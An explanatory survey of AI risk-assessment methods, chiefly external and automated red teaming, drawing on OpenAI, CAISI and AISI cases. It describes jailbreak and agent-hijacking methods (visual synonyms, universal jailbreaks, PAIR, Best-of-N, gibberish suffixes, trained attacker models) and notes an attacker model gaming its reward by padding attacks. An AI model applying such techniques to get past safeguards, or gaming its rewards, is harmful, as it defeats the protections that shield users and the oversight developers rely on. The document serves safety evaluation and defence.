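# External red teaming compared with automated red teaming, safety benchmarks, third-party audits and impact research

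## Five ways to assess the risk of an AI system

In external red teaming, people from outside an AI company deliberately search for ways to make its system fail or cause harm. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes it as "one tool for AI risk assessment and safety practices", alongside automated red teaming, safety benchmarks, third-party assessments, and research on the impacts of AI systems. Developers, governments and academic researchers use all five methods, mostly on the large general-purpose models behind products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. The methods differ in cost, in the skills they need and, above all, in what conclusions their results support.

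A chatbot, for example, might help someone make a pathogen. Some of the necessary knowledge is already on the internet and some is the hands-on skill of trained biologists, so nobody can tell in advance how much the chatbot adds. Each method addresses a different part of that question.

### What goes in and what comes out

In external red teaming, the developer gives outsiders, usually specialists, access to the chatbot and some instructions. The outsiders return a file of conversations that went wrong, with their notes on how serious each one is. A virologist, for example, might pose as a malicious student and judge from experience whether the replies would save the student time, money or training.

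Automated red teaming uses software, usually another AI model, to write the attacks. Engineers, most often the developer's own, give the attacking model a goal and a rule for judging success, and it produces attacks in bulk along with a count of how many worked. In the pathogen example, this method tests whether any of a great many phrasings gets past the chatbot's refusals.

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Anyone with access to the chatbot can run one and compare the score with that of last year's model or a competitor's model. One benchmark might measure the share of questions about laboratory technique that the chatbot answers correctly, and another might measure the share of dangerous requests that it refuses.

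In a third-party audit, an independent firm, non-profit or government institute judges a claim that a developer makes about its system. For example, the developer might state that its chatbot gives no meaningful help to someone making a biological weapon. The auditor examines the evidence for that claim, including internal records if the developer shares them. It might check whether the tests covered the version the public uses and whether the filter the company describes actually runs.

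Impact research uses trials, surveys and records of real use to estimate how an AI system affects the people who use it. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024), sent to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a trial the company ran on its GPT-4 model with biology experts and students. Half the participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and other ordinary sources; the other half could also use GPT-4. The company found "at most a mild uplift" in access to information about making biological threats, which was too small to be conclusive.

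Someone with access to information about a pathogen may still be unable to make it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial with novices in a physical laboratory. The best models already outperformed experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and of troubleshooting laboratory protocols, but those scores could not show whether a novice would be able to get the knowledge from the model and use it at the bench. The trial was run to fill that gap in the evidence.

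### Who tests, and how

The names of the five methods describe different things, so the methods can overlap. "External" describes who does the testing, and "automated" describes how they do it. A benchmark is a tool, an audit is defined by its purpose, and impact research is defined by its subject. An outside auditor can therefore run an automated attack or a benchmark as part of an audit. For example, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is largely meant to help third-party evaluators run benchmarks that other people wrote. It is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and government bodies.

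Work on the biological safeguards of OpenAI's products shows how much these categories can overlap. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, non-public prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with certain guardrails removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. A team with expertise in both biosecurity and attacks on AI then looked for weaknesses. This was external red teaming because outsiders did the attacking. It also gave an independent body the kind of evidence that a third-party assessment relies on. To count as an audit, it would also have needed a stated standard against which the institute judged the company.

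Ahmad and colleagues sort red teaming by whether the testers work inside or outside the developer and whether the testing is manual, automated or mixed. Most other testing can be sorted the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model the company released in September 2026, describes GPT-Red, an in-house model that OpenAI uses to attack its other models. Outside testers also use software. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) reports that the company engaged outside experts for both manual and automated testing.

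| | People | Software | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inside the developer** | Staff probe an early version before outsiders see it | GPT-Red generates attacks on OpenAI's models | Staff write sample attacks and a model produces variations |
| **Outside the developer** | Biologists question the chatbot at the developer's invitation | An independent evaluator runs a public benchmark | Invited experts use automated tools for part of their testing |

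Real projects often fit more than one cell. Outside red teamers found gaps in the protections of DALL-E 3, an image generator, and OpenAI then had GPT-4 write many more prompts based on theirs. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran some tests jointly with Gray Swan, an outside firm that builds automated attack tools. OpenAI also assembled a fixed set of prompts, some about biology, that its attacking models had written to defeat earlier models. This set came from automated red teaming but is used as a benchmark. Impact research doesn't fit the grid well because the people in a trial are the ones being studied.

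Official bodies have classified these methods differently. In a pilot of its evaluation programme, NIST (2025) used three levels: model testing with a pre-defined set of prompts, red teaming by human testers who tried to break an application's rules, and field testing, in which people used the application much as they would in ordinary life. Under NIST's definition, humans do the red teaming, so what other organisations call automated red teaming has no obvious place.

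The pilot's example results suggest that the choice of method matters. NIST scored risk from 0 to 10, with higher scores worse. A meal-planning application scored 6.30 in model testing, 3.39 under red teaming and 2.80 in the field. An application that had to discuss television series without revealing the plot, a harmless stand-in for guarding dangerous information, showed the opposite pattern, scoring 2.29, 3.55 and 4.29. The tests were small (the meal planner's model test used only eight prompts), so these figures cannot rank the methods. But a reader who saw only the meal planner's field test, or only the television application's model test, would have thought that application much safer than its other results suggested.

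### Four distinctions

A *model* is the trained core of a product. Ahmad and colleagues define it as algorithms and statistical models that learn from data to make predictions or decisions. A *system* is one or more models together with the inputs, hardware, software and interface around them. For example, a filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses is part of the system, so a tester who attacks the model alone doesn't encounter it. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests on GPT-6 Astra without the extra safeguards that it uses in production, so an attack that succeeded in those tests might not work for a member of the public. The parts of a system around the model can also create risk, and OpenAI has red teamed new products that contained no new model.

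A *capability* is something a model can do. A *tendency*, which much of the literature calls a propensity, is something it is likely to do, and a *safeguard* is a protection that should stop the harmful result. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science treats tests of each as a separate kind of work, and studies of human uplift (how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it) as another. The chatbot would have a high capability, a low tendency and a weak safeguard if it knew a great deal about growing viruses and never mentioned any of it unprompted, but revealed it in response to a cleverly worded request.

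Confusing the three leads to mistakes. If the chatbot refuses every question in a biology test, it scores zero because of its safeguards, and the test hasn't measured its knowledge. Testers who want to measure capability therefore try to draw out the system's strongest performance, which is called elicitation. They may reword prompts to avoid refusals, or ask the developer for a version with fewer guardrails, like the ones the UK institute received.

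The words *evaluation* and *assessment* are more confusing because organisations use them differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them, and verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true. An assessment involves evaluation, verification or both. An audit is a systematic kind of assessment, and the audits the paper proposes for leading developers would depend on deep access to non-public information. The International Network uses "evaluation" more narrowly, for a set of tasks that testers present to a model. A virology benchmark is an evaluation in both senses, but a study of how the company decides whether to release the chatbot is one only in the wider sense, as is much third-party work.

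The last distinction is between finding a failure and estimating how often it occurs. One conversation in which the chatbot provides a dangerous step proves that it can do so. To estimate how often it does, evaluators have to define a population of requests, draw a sample and count the failures. OpenAI conceded in its 2024 submission to NIST that red teaming on its own does not measure how likely or how severe harmful output is. Red teamers choose inputs they expect to cause failures, so their success rate reflects their own skill as well as the system's weakness.

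A fixed test set does not solve this by itself. OpenAI built one for GPT-6 Astra from conversations that its existing models were handling badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Such a set is useful for comparing two models on hard cases, but it cannot be used to estimate how many of the chatbot's users will receive a dangerous answer this month.

A failure rate that is low enough for ordinary users can offer little protection against an attacker, who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at one in a thousand and *n* at a thousand, that is about 63 per cent. Independence is a simplification, because real attackers learn from their failures, which helps them, and may lose their accounts, which hinders them. For its tests with attackers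 that adapt over several turns, OpenAI reports results by the number of attempts allowed, and the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all *n* attempts.

### Where the term came from

The red in "red team" comes from war games. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025), the Prussian army adopted a tabletop exercise called Kriegsspiel in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) traces the US military's formal use of the term to the 1960s. In the 1980s the National Security Agency applied the idea to computing, using independent evaluators who played attackers against classified systems, and in the 1990s organisations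 hired "tiger teams" to do much the same job. AI companies borrowed the practice from computer security, but the term still has no settled meaning. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) calls it "fuzzy", while Majumdar and colleagues complain that an exercise for challenging a whole plan has been reduced to looking for flaws in finished models. OpenAI had made preliminary risk assessments for its earlier GPT-3 and Codex models, but Ahmad and colleagues date its external red teaming of major releases to DALL-E 2, an image generator, in 2022. That February, before the release, the company invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws, according to a press article reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

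## How an external red teaming campaign works

The researchers who probed DALL-E 2 in 2022 took part in what Ahmad and colleagues call a campaign, an effort of limited scope to test one model, system or area of concern. The developer picks testers suited to its open questions, decides which version of the system to give them, supplies an interface and instructions, and then sorts their findings. Each of these choices involves a tradeoff, and the early ones limit what the results can show.

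Ahmad and colleagues describe their own company's practice, so their white paper is a better guide to how a campaign should run than to how campaigns turn out. Evidence on outcomes comes from system cards and accounts of individual tests, most of which OpenAI also wrote.

### What developers want from outsiders

The white paper lists four purposes for external red teaming. The most straightforward is to discover risks nobody had thought of. For example, red teamers testing GPT-4o, a model that takes in and produces speech, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice when answering, without being asked.

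Developers also want outsiders to test existing safeguards. Red teamers got past OpenAI's defences against sexually explicit DALL-E images by using "visual synonyms", which are requests for innocent things that look like the blocked content when drawn. A filter that searches for forbidden words doesn't catch these requests. OpenAI strengthened the defences before it released the system.

Domain experts are useful because some judgements need specialist knowledge. For example, scientists assessed how well OpenAI's o1 models could write protocols for biological experiments and how the models handled laboratory safety. A campaign on election material might need someone who knows a region's politics.

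The last purpose is independence. Ahmad and colleagues argue that outside experts strengthen trust in the results by reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest. This is the weakest of the four claims, because the company picks the testers, chooses the version they see and usually decides what to publish. A report that testers found nothing serious is more credible if they were free to report the opposite, whereas a discovery like the voice imitation is equally valuable whoever makes it.

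OpenAI has found campaigns most useful for systems that do something new. Its examples include editing part of an image, which came with DALL-E in 2022, and running code. People have little experience with such a feature at first, so they don't know what a good benchmark for it would measure.

### Questions and people

A campaign starts from a threat model, which describes what could go wrong and which dangers matter most. Ahmad and colleagues want each area of testing to include questions of the form "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" In the natural sciences, testers might ask whether the model makes dangerous work faster, cheaper, more accurate or possible with less training, and what happens when someone relies on it for a laboratory task it does badly. Testers looking for bias might ask whether the model treats job applicants differently by race or religion when an employer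 uses it for screening.

Questions like these help show whether a finding matters. A chatbot's correct explanation of a laboratory technique seems unremarkable until someone asks whether it would save a novice a month of work. But the questions also limit where testers look. OpenAI's staff usually set the first priorities, since they have seen the early test results and know what the model should be able to do, but they may all overlook the same problems. Ahmad and colleagues expect outsiders to correct this by narrowing or widening the areas of testing as they go, which they can do only if the plan leaves them time.

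The questions then determine the team. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and the model's ability to act on its own and seek power. For DALL-E 3, it was more concerned with misleading images and bias in how the model depicted people. A team may consist of individual experts, an academic group or a company that sells red teaming, and its members can differ in profession, education, age, gender, country and language.

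The more languages a campaign covers, the less thoroughly a given number of testers can examine each one. For GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 external red teamers, who came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them. Some of those languages probably had only one or two testers, too few to examine every risk. But relying on English-only testing or in-house staff may be worse. According to Majumdar and colleagues, most testing is still limited to English, and most red teamers on company payrolls have little training in languages, culture, history, law or ethics.

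A company's own staff still do some things better than outsiders. They can look at a system early and tell the external team where to start, and they can test what the company can't show outsiders because of trade secrets or legal limits.

### Which version to hand over

Ahmad and colleagues describe four levels of access. The choice among them decides what a successful attack means.

| Version supplied | What the developer gains | What the developer gives up |
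|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model without safeguards | An early view of raw capabilities, in time to influence later training | The model is awkward to use, may need separate engineering work and does not show how safe the product will be |
| Unreleased model with some safeguards | A test of refusals and of abilities that later training adds | The results still do not describe the product |
| Unreleased model with safeguards in both the model and the surrounding system | A test of filters and other outer protections before the public arrives | Account bans and the company's response to detected misuse may be missing |
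| Released product | A test of everything a real user would meet, including account bans | The findings come after the public has had access |

A model without safeguards can look less capable than the finished product because it may not have gone through post-training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions, among other things. To elicit capabilities, testers would often do better with a "helpful-only" model, a usable model with fewer guardrails, like the one the UK institute received.

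Early findings also become outdated. If testers spend a month on a snapshot and the developer then adds a filter, much of their work describes a system that no longer exists. Waiting for the released product avoids this, but then the public can run into failures before the testers do.

Real arrangements mix the levels. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes two of them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within NIST, had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate websites on a user's behalf. CAISI's team used this access to learn how the product was built, then attacked the released version.

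The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deeper access when it tested OpenAI's biological safeguards. Besides the prototypes and the internal policy, OpenAI let AISI read the chain of thought, or written reasoning, of the models that monitor conversations for danger. The company also switched off selected protections, including account bans, so that the testers could examine one layer at a time. This made the search faster, but it also led AISI to failures that, as OpenAI points out, a criminal without such help would find much harder to reach. The number of flaws found this way is therefore a poor estimate of the number that real attackers could exploit.

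### Instructions, interface and records

Testers receive instructions covering the system, its safeguards, the most important risks and how to write up a finding. OpenAI often leaves these instructions open-ended when it wants to learn about new risks. For a structured test, it may fix the subject, the threat model and the form of the report in advance. Open-ended instructions suit discoveries that would have been hard to specify beforehand, such as GPT-4o's voice imitation. Structured instructions make it possible to compare two testers' work, but testers may not record a strange result that falls outside the plan.

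The interface also affects what testers try. An API lets them send requests from their own software, so they can test thousands of variations on one attack, but experts who cannot program can't use it. The consumer product shows testers what ordinary users will see. OpenAI has also built special platforms that display several answers to the same prompt side by side, which helps because a model may refuse a request once and grant it the next time. GPT-4o's testers used an internal tool in the first three phases of their campaign and the full iPhone app in the fourth. The first phase had only ten people, who worked with early versions of the model still in development.

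A typical record contains the prompt and the reply, or the whole conversation, along with a category, a risk level on a set scale and a note on how the tester arrived at that level. The note matters because a virologist and a lawyer may both write "high" and mean quite different things. A fixed format makes it easy to reuse the record in later tests. The format works less well for systems that act over many steps, because the failure may lie in a file the system changed an hour before its final reply. Ahmad and colleagues expect the format to change as such systems become more common.

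### Sorting findings against policy

Once the company has the records, it has to decide which of them show failures. Staff check whether an existing policy covers the behaviour and, if so, whether the behaviour breaks it. If no policy applies, they must write one or change what they want the model to do. The imitated voice was one such case. It raised a risk of fraud and impersonation, but it was also a fault in the product, which should have used only its preset voices. OpenAI built a safeguard against it and a test for it.

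Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that red teamers and the company may disagree at this stage about what behaviour is acceptable, and the company has the last word. Sorting findings by policy keeps engineers from investigating every complaint, but it can also exclude a problem that the people who wrote the policy did not foresee. Some policies cannot be checked against a single reply, because the company enforces them by monitoring accounts over time.

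The line between a failure and a proper use is hardest to draw where the same skill serves attack and defence. OpenAI asked outside security advisers where the safeguards on GPT-5.5, a model it released in April 2026, might get in the way of legitimate work. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the advisers wanted much authorised research on software flaws to stay available, as long as it was limited to systems the researcher owned, open-source code or laboratory settings. They thought some advanced work was too sensitive to open to everyone but important for verified defenders. If a red teamer gets the model to find a flaw in a program, the result may therefore be a failure or a proper use, depending on who is asking.

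### Campaigns since 2025

In July 2025, a small CAISI team with mixed skills found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. The team initially thought that OpenAI's defences would stop any attacker from exploiting them. It then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, in which hostile text that the agent reads takes over its behaviour. The combined attack worked in about half of attempts. Under certain conditions, it would have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI's report.

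Testers would have missed this if they had examined only the model, or if they had done a conventional security review that ignored the AI. CAISI's team knew both AI and security, and it used ChatGPT Agent itself to help look for the flaws.

AISI's biological work lasted longer, from May 2025 through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, which are single attack patterns that work across many requests. It would test a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would test it again. The work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some of the flaws were in the product's configuration and let harmful material in or out without triggering any filter.

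By the end of the project, universal attacks on the full set of safeguards required sophisticated techniques, and developing one triggered many warnings. An ordinary user who tried would probably have lost their account before finishing. This result is more useful than a verdict of "safe" or "broken" because it describes what an attack would require. The result is AISI's view as OpenAI reported it, and both had invested months in the project.

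When AISI tested GPT-5.5, it developed a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work. The jailbreak drew forbidden content for every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including in long sessions where the model was using tools. OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards, but AISI could not confirm that they worked because the version OpenAI had provided had a configuration problem.

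OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that AISI's testers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build their own harness, the software that surrounds a model and manages its work. The harness carried the attack pattern from one turn to the next and reused it across the whole set of requests. OpenAI thinks a test restricted to simpler prompting could have missed how severe the attack becomes with such support. The company also warns that testers with too large a budget can make a problem look more likely or more serious than it is.

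Six hours is very little time for an organised group with the same skills. But few attackers have those skills, and OpenAI also monitors ordinary accounts and can ban an attacker who uses one. The figure is best taken as the time one expert team needed for one attack on one version.

OpenAI's other external campaigns on GPT-5.5 had better results. In the biological tests, expert red teamers did get harmful answers out of the model after sustained work, but a separate classifier, a program that labels text as dangerous or not, identified the relevant high-priority jailbreaks. OpenAI reports that the safeguards at launch blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from its biological and cyber campaigns. This shows that the company fixed the jailbreaks it knew about, but gives little idea of how long the next team would need to find another.

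The later accounts describe automated testing more precisely than human testing. The summary of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that the company's automated search for universal jailbreaks used more than 700,000 hours of processing time on graphics processors, the chips that run AI models. It describes the human work only in general terms, saying that expert humans and external testers "used a diverse set of approaches to find gaps".

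OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, similarly describes external red teaming as part of a continuing programme but gives no team size, hours or separate result. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, against 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) credits "internal and external jailbreak testing" with helping to establish that Astra is harder to break, again without figures for the external share. Both documents are short and refer readers to the system card for more. Still, the 2024 account of GPT-4o stated up front how many outsiders took part, from how many countries and over which months.

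In July 2026 Microsoft announced the External Red Team Alliance. The alliance includes gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents and a network of specialists in particular languages, regions and kinds of attack who can join red teaming directly. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* presents both as a response to a gap in skills, since no single company team can know every language and field in which a model might do harm.

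The gifts differ from the usual funding for a campaign because they come with no required results, and Microsoft states that it does not want to steer the research towards its own products. That protects the researchers' freedom, but it also means that nobody has promised to test a particular system by a set date. The sums may be modest, as Pistorius (2026), in *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI*, reports that the University of Washington received $25,000. If the other 17 gifts were the same size, the total would be $450,000.

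### Bounties and public competitions

In a bug bounty, a company publishes a list of the flaws it will pay people to report. A competition adds a deadline and, often, larger prizes. Microsoft (2025) offered a 50 per cent bonus for critical flaws found during its Zero Day Quest, which covered its Copilot assistant along with cloud and business software. Microsoft's AI red team also trained participants.

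These formats reach far more people than an invitation list. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* puts the company's rewards at over $20 million in the year to June 2026, for 2,531 reports by 562 researchers in 64 countries, or about $7,900 a report. The largest reward was $200,000. The figures cover Microsoft's products in general, so they are weak evidence of how many AI failures such a programme finds. They do show that a large company can get hundreds of outside researchers to look for faults while paying only for the faults they find.

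Bounty hunters are paid by result, and those who find nothing usually report nothing, so a month without reports may mean that the safeguards are strong or that nobody tried. An invited team can report that it spent 200 hours on a safeguard and failed to break it. Bounty hunters also choose the problems that pay best, while a developer can ask an invited virologist to spend a week on an unglamorous question. And a company can hardly give the whole public an unreleased model, so most open programmes offer only the last of the four levels of access.

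Secrecy causes more trouble for AI than for most software. Microsoft encourages public disclosure under its usual rules for handling reported flaws, but a method for extracting advice on biological weapons is harder to publish safely, particularly if it also works on other companies' models. OpenAI's jailbreak bounty for GPT-5.5 was a compromise. The company called the bounty public but chose the researchers by invitation and application and asked them for universal jailbreaks, according to its announcement, quoted in thezvi's *GPT 5.5*.

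Majumdar and colleagues describe a public event at DEF CON, a hacker conference, as the largest AI red teaming exercise up to that time. It took place less than a year after ChatGPT came out, when few people in AI outside military or security circles had heard of red teaming.

### Where campaigns run into trouble

Cost is the most obvious limit. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours of testing in three campaigns on biological safeguards alone, or about two and a half years of full-time work for one person. Ahmad and colleagues concede that organisations with less money may be unable to do this kind of work at scale, which is one reason they want developers to turn findings into repeatable automated tests.

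The result also applies only to one version of the system on one date. Changes that developers make after release can remove old weaknesses or add new ones. The configuration problem in the GPT-5.5 test shows that even a small difference in setup can leave outsiders testing a different system from the one the public gets. OpenAI concluded from its 2025 projects that a continuing collaboration yields more than a single test before launch. Such a collaboration takes more staff time on both sides and may make the tester less independent of the company.

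Red teamers have to think like abusers and read what the system produces. Ahmad and colleagues warn that this can cause psychological harm, especially to members of marginalised groups, and recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. The risk complicates the choice of team, because the people best able to recognise a subtle slur are often the people it targets.

A successful campaign also produces records of new jailbreaks that would help attackers if they leaked, so companies restrict who sees them. This protects the public but makes it harder for other researchers to check the claims. Testing can also do harm more directly. Dunton (2026) reported in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that AISI's cyber test in July 2026 reached a real open-source software project.

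Early access to an unreleased model lets a scientist plan papers or products around it months before rivals can. Ahmad and colleagues call this "picking early winners" and say the issue needs attention, but they propose no remedy. Inviting more people would spread the advantage but also raise the risk of leaks.

The shortage of expert testers is the limit most likely to get worse. A graduate student could tell whether an early chatbot's crude answers about chemistry were dangerous. As models improve, judging their answers takes someone with at least as much knowledge of a narrow subject as the model has, and there may be only a few dozen such people. Safeguards also improve, so getting past them takes more effort. A campaign that keeps the same budget and the same kind of tester from one year to the next may therefore report fewer failures even if the danger has grown. Ahmad and colleagues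 hope that automated methods will take over the routine testing and leave people the cases that need judgement.

### The charge of security theater

Security theater is protection that makes people feel safer without making them much safer. The phrase entered this debate through *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024). Majumdar and colleagues summarize the argument that the field has no agreed scope, structure or evaluation criteria for red teaming exercises, and that some exercises may be performances that do little to reduce risk.

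This argument depends largely on the lack of a common standard. One developer might hire twenty specialists for three months and give them a version of its model without guardrails. Another might spend far less by asking a few friendly academics to try the finished product for an afternoon. Both could announce that external experts had red teamed their model. A customer or regulator cannot tell the two campaigns apart unless the reports describe the team, the access, the time and the rule for success.

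Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming has shrunk to a search for flaws in finished models. They also argue that it becomes "merely a performative exercise" unless a company tracks the findings, ranks them, fixes them and checks the fixes. The AI commentator thezvi found the tests in the GPT-5.5 system card, which included outside red teaming, "pretty thin" and doubted that they would catch a new alignment problem or a new dangerous capability.

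The best reply to the charge that red teaming is theater is that some campaigns have changed products. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, and it strengthened DALL-E against visual synonyms before release. The CAISI attack also ran through the whole product, which answers part of the complaint that testing is too narrow. A developer interested only in appearances would be unlikely to publish that a government team had broken its safeguards in six hours. But OpenAI chose to describe these cases, so they cannot show how often a finding leads to no change.

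Standards for red teaming are progressing, though mostly through plans and advice so far. OpenAI recommends in its playbook that a safeguard test match the attacker it is supposed to represent, and that the report state the claim under test, the configuration, the methods and the effort allowed. Readers could then tell a three-month campaign from one that lasted an afternoon. Microsoft announced in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) that it would work with NIST on more systematic and reproducible adversarial tests, including shared datasets and procedures. OpenAI says it is developing a common scale for rating jailbreaks with industry partners. AISI proposed principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse in February 2025. After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI promised to bring together national institutes, independent evaluators and other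 developers to improve shared practice for high-risk tests.

Making external red teaming campaigns completely uniform would be a mistake. An open-ended search works because testers can choose what to try, and a standard script would turn it into a benchmark. The report is easier to standardise than the search. A common form for stating who tested what, for how long and with what help would answer most of the objection to the lack of uniformity, and experts such as virologists could still choose their own questions.

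External red teaming does not determine what happens after a bad result. Ahmad and colleagues write that it needs "externally specified thresholds" and a way to hold companies accountable for the risks it uncovers. AISI found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 and could not verify the fix. OpenAI's own safety advisory group judged the cyber safeguards sufficient, and the company released the model.

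## How automated red teaming works

Automated red teaming took its present form at DeepMind, where Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used one language model to find the failures of another. Hiring people to write test questions was expensive and limited how many questions a developer could try. The team instead prompted Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, with the words "List of questions to ask someone" and generated half a million questions. A chatbot built on the same model answered them. A smaller model, trained on conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots, then classified 18,444 of the answers, or 3.7 per cent, as offensive.

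Some of the failures suggested a fix. For example, the chatbot told a joke about dyslexic people that the team found 546 times in the training data.

### The attacker, the target and the judge

Later systems keep the same three parts and connect them in a loop:

1. The attacker proposes an input, usually in pursuit of a goal, such as getting the target to give out a phone number.
2. The target responds.
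3. The judge scores the response against the goal.
4. The score guides the attacker's next proposal.

The judge can be very simple. Perez and colleagues used a short program that detects phone numbers by their format, and it found them in 3,206 of a chatbot's 100,000 answers. Some of the numbers belonged to real people, and the chatbot gave out one hospital's number as its own.

The attacker that wrote the half-million questions got no feedback. When the team trained the attacker on the judge's scores, more than 40 per cent of its questions led to an offensive answer. Automated red teaming methods differ mainly in how they use this feedback.

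Templates and mutation are the simplest methods. A template is an attack with a blank that software fills with thousands of different words. In mutation, software alters existing attacks. *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (2026) describes one mutation method, Rainbow Teaming, which picks an attack from a pool and has other language models modify it repeatedly.

A search guided by a judge works on one forbidden request at a time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares several of these searches. In PAIR, an attacker model rewrites its prompt after seeing the target's reply and the judge's verdict. Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 slightly scrambled copies of a request and keeps the response that the judge rates most harmful. Other searches adjust a string of characters at the end of the request until the target is likely to agree, and the resulting string is often gibberish that no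 ordinary user would type.

A search has to start again for each request. Reinforcement learning instead trains the attacker to produce more attacks like those that scored well. This takes more computation at the start, but the trained attacker can then write attacks for requests that weren't in its training.

The newest attackers are agents that act out a whole scenario with the target over many messages and with simulated tools. Developers use them mostly to look for bad behavior that a single reply would not reveal.

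### Why a successful attacker repeats itself

Perez and colleagues trained their attacker by reinforcement learning, and 78 per cent of the most successful version's questions contained the word "invisible". Asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible often drew an offensive answer, so the attacker learned to generate many variations of that question.

Suppose that most of an attacker's questions work 5 per cent of the time and questions about invisibility work half the time. Training increases the share of invisibility questions in the next batch, so they receive more of the total reward and their share grows again. The attacker stops trying other ideas that might have worked just as well before it has tested them enough. If the reward depends only on success, the thousandth question about invisibility receives as much as the first, although the developer learns nothing from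 the thousandth.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured this narrowing in three training runs at Microsoft. The attacker wrote 16 attacks on each of 96 forbidden requests and received a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. After 24 updates, the average distance between its attacks on the same request was 61 to 63 per cent of what it had been before training. Its success rate on requests outside the 96 rose by between 58 and 81 percentage points. In two of the runs the attacks at first became more varied, so a developer who stopped early might have seen no narrowing. All three runs used the same reward, so its effect on the narrowing cannot be separated from that of training in general.

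Training an attacker model may not inevitably make its attacks less varied. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), the trained attackers that succeeded more often also tended to produce more varied attacks, though even the best produced slightly less varied attacks than the model did before training.

### Paying for novelty

The general remedy is to pay the attacker for trying something new:

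reward = success score + weight × distance from earlier attacks

To measure distance, software turns each attack into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings. It then compares the new attack's list with those of earlier attacks. The table applies the formula to three made-up attacks. The last column multiplies success by distance instead of adding them.

| Attack | Success | Distance | Reward, weight 0 | Reward, weight 0.5 | Reward, weight 2 | Success × distance |
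|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy of an old attack | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.975 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| New approach that often works | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.90 | 0.42 |
| Nonsense | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.495 | 1.92 | 0.02 |

With a weight of 0 on novelty, the near-copy gets the highest reward, so the attacker repeats itself. A weight of 0.5 favours the new approach, as the developer wants. With a weight of 2, nonsense gets the highest reward. Multiplying the two scores avoids this, because an attack that scores close to zero on either measure gets almost no reward.

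*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's companion to its white paper on external red teaming, describes a two-step method. The researchers first had a language model write a long list of goals, each with its own test of success. One harmless goal was to make the target model persuade a user to exercise daily, and its test was whether the reply "urges daily exercise". They then trained an attacker model on these goals. Because each goal had its own test, a trick that worked for one would not automatically earn a reward for the rest.

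The attacker made several attempts at each goal and received a higher reward when a new attempt differed from its earlier ones. Two attacks can name different crimes and still use the same satirical newspaper column as cover, so the ordinary distance between their numerical representations is a poor measure of how much their tactics differ. Beutel and colleagues therefore subtracted the part of each representation that reflected the goal and compared the rest, which was mostly style and tactics. They also penalised length, because the attacker had learned to raise its reward by padding its attacks with arbitrary text.

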